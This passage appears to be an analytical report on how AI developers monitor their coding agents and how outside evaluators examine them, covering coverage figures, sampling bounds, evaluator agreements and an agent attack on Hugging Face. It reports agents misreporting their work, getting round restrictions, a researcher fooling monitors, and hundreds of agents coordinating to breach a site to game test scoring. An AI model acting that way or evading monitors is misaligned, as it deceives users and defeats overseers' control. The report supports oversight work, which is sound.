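As a partial remedy, OpenAI sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes didn't flag. In the example, the filter misses two violations a day, so about 36 a year would fall into that sample. The developer could multiply the number found by 20 to estimate how many the filter had missed. The estimate would be too low if the reviewer also missed some, so people should read a random sample of the sessions that the reviewer cleared. The 5% check doesn't apply to internal use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex or to training runs for the most advanced models, because both go straight to the reviewer without passing through the probes.

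A miss rate can also go out of date. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, gave agents a second task alongside an ordinary one and asked another model, the monitor, to detect the second task. Detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the agent and the monitor, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February. A developer that upgrades its agents should therefore test its monitor again.

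### Approval under pressure of volume

People may also have to approve agents' actions in advance, but this check weakens as agents do more work. OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June 2026, the agents were still doing less work than the staff.

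Suppose one employee supervises three agents, each of which asks for permission every four minutes. The employee receives 360 requests in an eight-hour day. If each takes a minute to read properly, reading them all takes six hours, and the employee will probably soon start approving requests without reading them, the habit Shi and DiFranzo warned about.

OpenAI's figure measures how much work the agents do, not how carefully people check it. A developer could use its own records to measure how careful the checks are if the approval log stored when each request appeared and when the person answered. Someone who approves a 40-line command after one second has hardly reviewed it. The developer could also plant harmless test requests that break the policy and count how many of them staff approve. An outsider would learn more from that count than from the total number of approvals.

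Staff who read alerts face a similar problem, because a team that sees mostly false alarms may start dismissing real ones. In the example of 100,000 sessions, the random 5% sample would add about 47 false alarms a day, raising the number of sessions staff must read from 66 to about 113. The extra reading is probably worth it despite that risk. Careful reading has limits too, since the human annotators in Dai and colleagues' tests missed most of the altered records.

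### OpenAI's monitor in March 2026

In a March 2026 post, OpenAI described an earlier version of its system, which monitored coding agents that its own employees used. The monitor was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking at its highest reasoning setting. It received the whole session, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results. It then assigned a category and a severity within 30 minutes, according to Shapiro, and alerted safety and security staff to suspicious cases.

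Those 30 minutes began when the interaction ended. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) also describes the system as reviewing sessions after they finish. If an agent deleted a database at 10:00 in a session that lasted until 14:00, staff might not have heard about it until 14:30. By October, OpenAI was checking internal Codex traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarised its earlier work, and it was moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

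OpenAI said its monitor covered more than 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic, and that the rest came mostly from custom or local setups. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to staff, many of them from deliberate tests. None reached the highest severity level.

The 1,000 alerts don't measure how much misbehaviour occurred. OpenAI classed three behaviours as common: getting round restrictions, misreporting what the agent had done, and hiding doubts from the user. By "common" it meant that each occurred in less than 1% of traffic, which would be fewer than 200,000 of the 20 million sessions. The true number may be far lower, but most such cases could have occurred without any staff member reading about them.

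The results also don't show how much the monitor missed. It flagged every case that employees had reported, as well as others they hadn't, but this is an easy test because employees report what they notice. In another test, the monitor caught every attempt by an agent to covertly sabotage changes to OpenAI's code, but OpenAI considered the test unrealistically straightforward. It planned harder ones, including some to find out whether the monitor might collude with the agent it was watching. OpenAI also acknowledged that it couldn't yet say with confidence how often the monitor missed misbehaviour in ordinary use. The monitor raised no top-severity alerts, but top-severity cases may have occurred without being flagged.

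### The METR and Redwood pilot

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each had one researcher test OpenAI's monitoring as an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer. The two researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

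CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that an estimated 75 to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents was eligible for monitoring, counting only models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, applies the estimate more narrowly, to agent traffic through the Responses API, an interface that software uses to call OpenAI's models. Cross also reports that the estimate was substantially uncertain in both directions and that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible.

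Calling traffic "eligible" is a weaker claim than calling it "reviewed". It means that the monitor could access the traffic, but does not establish whether the monitor worked properly or correctly identified what the traffic contained.

The evaluators, from two outside organisations, also found several faults. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and another could have let them exceed their permissions. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed every fault affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. A short return visit to retest the same faults would provide better evidence than OpenAI's statement alone.

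OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, though they could in some earlier evaluations. Readers cannot check whether a redaction affected the conclusions. METR and Redwood expected future evaluations to be more transparent, and METR also expects different terms for its work with Anthropic (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

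An earlier exercise at Anthropic suggests how worrying such faults are. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes how a METR researcher who spent weeks inside the company acted in place of an AI model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they do much of their planning in reasoning that monitors can read. That conclusion depends on models continuing to reason in readable text and on the monitors receiving that text.

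### Why the coverage figures can't be compared

| State of the system | Who gave the figure | Activity counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Traffic from internal coding agents | More than 99.9% monitored |
| On and before 21 July 2026 | METR and Redwood | Internal Codex traffic | 99.2% eligible |
| On and before 21 July 2026 | METR and Redwood | Internal agent traffic through the Responses API, from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | 75 to 94% eligible |
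| October 2026 | OpenAI | Internal Codex traffic | All monitored |

OpenAI's March figure of 99.9% and the pilot's range of 75 to 94% describe different traffic, so the gap between them doesn't show that OpenAI exaggerated in March or that its coverage has since fallen sharply. The March figure is for coding agents at an earlier date, and the pilot's range is for traffic from stronger models. OpenAI was expanding the system while the evaluators were there, but they assessed it as it stood on and before their first day.

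The 99.9% and 99.2% figures are the most comparable, since both concern coding, but they don't establish a trend. The traffic from OpenAI's coding agents in March may not match the Codex traffic in July, and the first figure counts monitored traffic while the second counts eligible traffic. If both measured the same thing, the unmonitored share would have risen at least eightfold, from under 0.1% to 0.8%. To show a trend, OpenAI would have to publish the same measure of the same traffic at regular intervals.

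A coverage figure can also be accurate but leave out the activity that matters most. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Diario TI reports that the attack began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI had no active monitors for misalignment, or behaviour that departs from what the company intends. Even perfect coverage of coding agents would have revealed nothing about those evaluations. OpenAI now claims to monitor every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship.

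OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded system. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the recorded breach of Hugging Face. No independent check of this result has appeared, and OpenAI already knew what had happened when it expanded the system. A live case in September is better evidence, though one success doesn't show how often the monitors miss such activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that within 15 minutes, the monitors flagged an agent that had reached the internet during training, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

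### Forty-four incidents and where they came from

Published incidents also help in judging how well developers watch their agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, along with information about how they used and monitored agents. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but not have made them highly robust.

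For the report, METR collected cases in which agents had acted clearly against their users' intentions, 44 so far. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives their origins:

| Origin | Incidents | Who supplied the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 | METR |
| Anthropic's system cards, which are reports on its models | 21 | Anthropic |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | OpenAI |
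| Anonymous reports from participating companies | 2 | The companies |

Developers therefore supplied 26 of the 44, or 59%. METR quickly reviewed more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating and chose the 18 it found most interesting. For the public documents, it had an AI agent search for incidents and kept every one with enough detail. Neither group is a random sample of what agents do.

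The collection shows that agents from more than one developer sometimes deceive users or exceed their instructions. It can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many sessions the incidents came from. Anthropic supplied seven times as many published cases as OpenAI, but this may only mean that it publishes more. None of the published cases came from Google or Meta, which isn't evidence that their agents behave better, since those companies may publish less.

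METR points out that no agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44. This is only weak evidence about other incidents, because if an agent did erase the evidence, the developer would be less likely to notice and the case would be less likely to reach METR. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

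The terms of the study may have narrowed the evidence further. Companies could have their non-public information redacted or made anonymous, and could withdraw silently before approving its use. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, which gave METR more independence than in some of its earlier work.

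In a later evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR argued that reports of misbehaviour can be reassuring. OpenAI had shared incidents in which the model cheated or concealed what it had done, and METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If a future model produced far fewer reports, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. This is a sound reason not to treat a falling count as progress, but the reports are weaker evidence of safety, since a monitor that catches clumsy deception may still miss skilful deception. METR concluded that it would need deep access to internal systems to tell whether a model was behaving better or avoiding detection. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the evaluation, but says it changed no conclusions as a result.

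Other counts suggest that 44 is a tiny fraction of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic incidents, many of them unpublished, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, which relays reporting by Axios. Many may be minor, and most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

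The Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the UK government, collects reports that people post on the social network X, so its count doesn't depend on AI companies' disclosures. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), it recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, including over 300 in July, almost twice the number in June. The rise in July could reflect worse behaviour, more people using agents or more interest in the subject. The count misses incidents that nobody notices and posts about, including those inside AI companies that no outsider saw. Most of the posts came from software developers.

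METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*. Such a log would make it possible to calculate incident rates if it also recorded how many sessions the company had and had not reviewed, and the review method it used.

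### What a clean sample can show

Random sampling avoids the problem of hand-picked incidents, but only for recorded activity. Suppose a developer's agents take one million actions in a month, and the records cover 850,000 of them (85%). An examiner draws 3,000 of the covered actions at random, checks each one carefully and finds no violation.

The rest may still include some violations. As in the surprise check on payments, a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one violation if 0.1% of the covered actions broke the rules. Since 0.1% of 850,000 is 850, the examiner can report with 95% confidence that the covered actions included no more than about 850 violations.

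The sample includes only recorded actions, so it would be the same even if all 150,000 unrecorded actions were violations. Applying the same 0.1% to the unrecorded actions would give 150 violations, but that assumes they resemble the recorded ones. They may well differ, because custom setups often escape monitoring, and an agent or employee with something to hide has a reason to work where actions aren't monitored.

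The table repeats the calculation for other levels of coverage, including both ends of the pilot's range. The table is only an illustration because the pilot estimated shares of traffic, which may not equal shares of actions.

| Coverage | Upper bound among covered actions | Actions the sample says nothing about |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | About 750 | 250,000 |
| 85% | About 850 | 150,000 |
| 94% | About 940 | 60,000 |
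| 99.9% | About 1,000 | 1,000 |

A larger sample improves only the middle column. At 85% coverage, checking 30,000 actions instead of 3,000 would cut the bound from about 850 to about 85, but 150,000 actions would still be unrecorded. Once the first sample has turned up no problems, the developer would usually gain more by improving coverage.

If the developer kept transcripts of the 150,000 actions but its AI monitor never read them, the examiner can include those actions in the sample. Finding no violations in a sample of 3,000 from the full million would then limit the total to about 1,000. If the developer kept no record of them, the examiner has to look for traces elsewhere, such as in the logs of the systems that received the actions.

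The bound also holds only if the examiner recognises every violation in the sample. If the examiner notices only half, the bound doubles to about 1,700. The examiner must also choose each action separately. An examiner who reads 30 whole transcripts of 100 actions each has also checked 3,000 actions, but violations may cluster in a few runs. If 30 randomly chosen transcripts are clean, the examiner can conclude only that no more than about 10% of the covered runs contained a violation.

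## Terms on which outsiders examine a developer's records

An examiner can draw a random sample of 3,000 actions only if the developer provides its full log and lets the examiner choose the sample. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outsiders access, under agreements that differ widely on these points. Either company can call the result an independent assessment, so a reader has to check who appoints and pays the examiner, who chooses the data, which systems and staff the examiner can reach, how long the work lasts, what the developer can redact, who decides on publication, and what happens after an adverse finding.

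### The Gujarat experiment

Good evidence that such terms change what examiners report comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting plants to submit regular environmental audits, but each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. An auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative over two years. They took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

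1. Each plant received an auditor drawn at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
3. Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, a step called back-checking.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The other plants kept the old system, and the researchers had pollution remeasured there too. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). According to the repeat measurements, the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

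Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest firms. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread between plants, and the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts.

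The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The plants also had a reason to clean up, because the regulator could punish them and even close them down. If the reports had gone to a body without such powers, they might have become more honest without reducing pollution.

### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match him. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, names three organisations: METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and the consultancy Accenture, which is taking part through its AI business, Faculty. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR and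 three others: Apollo Research, which studies whether models could secretly work against their developers; Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings; and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Anthropic chose all three organisations | OpenAI chose all four, and must approve each Transluce staff member |
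| Who pays | METR takes no fee but receives access and free use of models | METR and Transluce take no fee. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, devices and workspace |
| Who chooses the data | METR can search with internal tools. SecureBio reviews one chapter of a risk report | OpenAI selects the models, evaluations and training run. METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Access to systems | METR has roughly what Anthropic's risk staff have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. The others have less | Selected resources such as model versions, training data and monitoring records, depending on the assessor |
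| Access to staff | Employees may talk to METR as they would to a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Apollo may talk to pre-approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Duration | Ongoing for METR, one report at a time for SecureBio | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance for METR, which may dispute redactions publicly | Confidential information. Apollo and Transluce may explain how redactions affected their conclusions |
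| Publication | METR needs no approval, but SecureBio does | Apollo will publish two reports. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| After an adverse finding | METR can publish it, and Anthropic decides what to change | Transluce's unredacted report goes to a board committee, and OpenAI decides what to change |

Anthropic plans three levels of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio is at the lowest level and METR is at the top. Evaluators at the middle level will receive more information than those at the lowest and can publish without approval. Accenture's work includes model evaluations and adversarial testing, but its access and publication rights are more limited than METR's. "Outside evaluators examine Anthropic" could therefore mean that six people work there with company laptops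 and desks, or that evaluators write a review that Anthropic must approve before publication.

### How much of the Gujarat design the agreements share

Each developer picks its own examiners rather than having them assigned at random, and experts told Reuters that this raises doubts about independence. No central fund pays for the examinations, although METR and Transluce remove part of the conflict of interest by refusing fees. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations but accepts tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

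An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose its access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and isn't meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

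The argument about authority is stronger than the argument about friendships. METR has published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed, including one discussed below, so its ties haven't kept it silent. But Anthropic can end the arrangement and choose a more agreeable evaluator next time. Anthropic compares its scheme with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but a bank can't dismiss those examiners. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

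Goodfire's position at OpenAI is more awkward because OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an outsider should probably count it as help for the developer and rely on the other three for independent findings. OpenAI's protocols do cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which usually limit how soon people can move between an examiner and the company it examined.

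Back-checks would be the easiest feature to add. At OpenAI, Apollo and METR will both look at whether monitoring catches misbehaviour, so their results may overlap, but the overlap depends on how OpenAI divided up the topics. In a true back-check, a second team would repeat a random part of the first team's work. Suppose an evaluator reaches 40 findings and a second team repeats eight of them, the same 20% as in Gujarat. If a quarter of the findings are wrong, the chance that the eight include at least one wrong finding is about

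1 − 0.75^8 = 90%.

If only 5% are wrong, the chance falls to 34%. The second team would mostly catch careless or compliant evaluators, which was also the purpose of the Gujarat back-checks.

Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke with standard instruments, but few organisations can investigate an advanced AI model, and those few may already work with a competitor. A developer also has legitimate reasons to screen anyone it lets into its most sensitive systems. An outside body could still keep a list of three or four qualified evaluators and pick one at random for each assessment. The developer could object to a particular evaluator on security grounds, but would have to give its reasons in writing.

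### Who chooses the data

If the developer selects the records, a large sample is no more useful than a small one for estimating how many violations the other records contain. Finding no violations in 3,000 actions limits the likely number in the rest only if the examiner chose those actions at random.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which Transluce will see select alignment evaluations (OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended), safety documents, and many transcripts from past training and testing. Transluce can request more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

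Publishing the requests is a valuable safeguard that takes very little effort. If Transluce asks for every transcript in which a monitor raised an alert and OpenAI supplies only a tenth of them, readers will know that OpenAI limited the sample, though not what the other transcripts contain. The log of requests would be more useful if it also recorded when each was made and granted, because a developer that grants a request in the fifth week of a six-week assessment leaves little time to examine the records.

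METR can investigate more freely, but only within one training run. OpenAI chose its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can look for misbehaviour with its own searches and experiments, using records from the run and copies of the model saved at different stages. If METR finds no serious misbehaviour, that supports a claim about this run but not about OpenAI's other runs.

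How long examiners have also affects what they can discover. The three weeks of the July monitoring pilot were enough to find faults in systems that OpenAI had pointed out, but finding a system that nobody mentioned takes longer. A team that stays indefinitely has more chance of noticing one, but its members may come to share the developer's outlook, as Kendall saw police custody visitors do with the officers they met every week. Replacing part of the team each year would reduce this risk without losing everything the team had learned.

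### The promise of employee-like access

Critics say OpenAI's agreements fall well short of what Altman promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports the objections of Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale. She says the assessors have very narrow scopes, only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers the interviews important because employees point out what assessors have overlooked.

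Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI makes the final decision on much of what the assessors will investigate. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October. In that proposal, METR asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

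OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and help establish good practice. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

Both descriptions may be accurate, because access can be deep without being like an employee's. The best evidence on whether OpenAI has kept the promise comes from Transluce, one of its assessors. Transluce expects to see internal information that outside evaluators have rarely seen, but states that its access "is not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, so OpenAI hasn't yet given Transluce what Altman promised. The two plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

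Anthropic has come closer with METR, though an employee who worked on model architecture would know things that METR can't see. According to Clubic, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Withholding these details could matter for oversight because some possible designs would have models do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read, and an evaluator that doesn't know the design may not know how much a monitor is missing.

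### Apollo's rules on redactions and employees

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The third is closest to the earlier claims about logs, because proving it requires records of all internal use.

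Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. These terms protect Apollo's conclusions better than the evidence for them. If Apollo reports that a monitor misses a certain kind of deception and OpenAI has the examples removed, readers will learn of the problem but will have to trust Apollo on how serious it is.

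The rule on employees is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. In an invented example, an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for two days during training. Apollo then has three options:

- It can look for a gap in the monitoring records and report the gap without citing the engineer.
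- It can ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account.
- If OpenAI declines, it can report that OpenAI refused an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

There are good reasons for such a rule. An engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. The rule also pushes Apollo towards records, which are usually better evidence than memory. But it works worst when the records are missing or wrong, because that is when an employee's account matters most. In the example, if the same fault stopped both the monitor and its log, Apollo would depend on OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account.

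Asking for confirmation can also expose the engineer. If only three people knew about the monitor, OpenAI could easily guess who had spoken. Employees who haven't been approved in advance have even less privacy, because Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with them. METR's October proposal asked for private staff interviews, which would avoid this problem. A workable compromise would let staff speak to the evaluator in confidence. The evaluator would then request records from a much longer period, so that the request didn't reveal what prompted it.

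### The dismissed researchers

Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why it dismissed them.

In its first statement, quoted in AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, OpenAI accused the three researchers it had fired of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's security team suspected them of leaking details of the company's model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security officers examined the researchers' personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal. On 9 October,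 OpenAI said its investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. In the full statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

The researchers reject this account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni denied leaking intellectual property. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers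 in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three believe OpenAI dismissed them for their safety advocacy. They had raised concerns about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI hasn't published the results of its investigation, and evidence that would have helped either side may have been lost when the messages disappeared. The researchers could have broken the rules and also been right about the designs. An independent reviewer with access to OpenAI's file and the researchers' evidence could reach a fairer judgment than either party, without publishing any secrets.

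Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make staff a poorer source of evidence. Employees who don't know which remarks to an evaluator could end their careers will probably say as little as possible. Wang warned that her former colleagues would draw this lesson from the episode. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the episode as a pretext to withdraw from METR. OpenAI has since signed a new agreement with METR instead, though on narrower terms than METR wanted.

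Clear rules would help both sides. Anthropic tells its employees what they may not share with METR and encourages them to share the rest, so an employee can clearly discuss a monitoring fault but not pass on an architecture diagram. OpenAI's approved list also makes clear who may talk, but it may not include an employee who has seen something alarming. A developer that wants candid staff could put the permitted subjects in writing and have someone outside the employee's management chain review any dismissal connected with an evaluator.

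### Redaction and adverse findings

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. Anthropic then prepared changes to the report. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them, and promised to publish another if the final changes affected its opinion.

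Readers could see what METR had criticised before Anthropic responded. If a developer can correct its report privately and its evaluator publishes only the final verdict, the public never learns that the first version was inadequate. But the episode shows only that a published criticism led Anthropic to revise its argument. METR couldn't require Anthropic to change a safeguard or delay a model.

Redaction can leave readers with a conclusion they can't check. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewed employees, but Anthropic's redactions limited how fully METR could explain its more detailed estimates, according to NDTV. METR's team also had some disagreements about the findings, which makes the missing detail more important.

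Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. The second reason is serious, since METR was already worried about rapid acceleration, but a developer can give that reason for removing almost any technical detail. METR's work began before the October arrangement and was separate from it, so it doesn't show how strictly Anthropic will apply its new redaction categories.

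A second reader could check redactions without making the redacted material public. For METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. A different evaluator could check METR's own reports in the same way. Anthropic's rules make informal checking difficult, because even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

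At OpenAI, Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Disputes about access or redactions can also go to the committee. The committee is separate from the managers whose work Transluce will examine, but it is part of the same organisation. It will be the only reader outside management to see Transluce's results on internal-only models, which may be the most important results in the report for agents that work inside OpenAI.

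### The White House accord and state legislation

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

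OpenAI presents its four agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic cites the same accord for an arrangement with much broader access. If both qualify, the accord lets each company decide how much an examiner can see. An examiner who is refused access can complain publicly or withdraw, but can't use the accord to obtain a log.

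State lawmakers have also taken up AI audits, in Illinois with SB 315 and in California with two 2025 bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced, SB 813 provided for the state's attorney general to designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. If developers can choose among competing certifiers, the certifiers have much the same reason to please them as Gujarat's auditors had under the old system. AB 1405 proposed that auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain AI audits, and that the agency give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct.

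A register can help a customer avoid a dishonest auditor, but even an honest auditor needs access to the records. An audit law would do most for outsiders if it let the examiner specify the data, gave the developer a deadline to supply it, and penalised the developer for refusing or for having deleted it. Without such penalties, missing evidence can leave a developer better off, as the lost grant log in the March email case showed.

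Courts already have some of these powers. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the same week that OpenAI announced its assessors. Parties to an American civil case can usually demand relevant documents from each other, and a judge can limit who sees trade secrets and penalise a party that destroys evidence. But a lawsuit normally comes after the harm, and by then the developer may have legitimately deleted the records under its ordinary retention schedule.

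## Reconstructing an incident: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

After an agent causes harm, an investigator has to work from whatever records survive. The work has six steps: preserve the records, define the scope, collect records from every party, test whether they are complete, rebuild the timeline and publish the findings. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good example to work through because OpenAI, which ran the agents, and Hugging Face both published accounts of it. OpenAI also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research read the agents' transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings and details what their evidence could not show.

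### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. Perhaps 30 to 40% of its tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but from 8 July they exchanged messages through a shared internal service, which the investigators call the message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and ended on 13 July. Most of them were looking for information about how the test was scored, so they could pass without solving their tasks.

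Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security software raised an alert about the company's network on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

### Preserving the records

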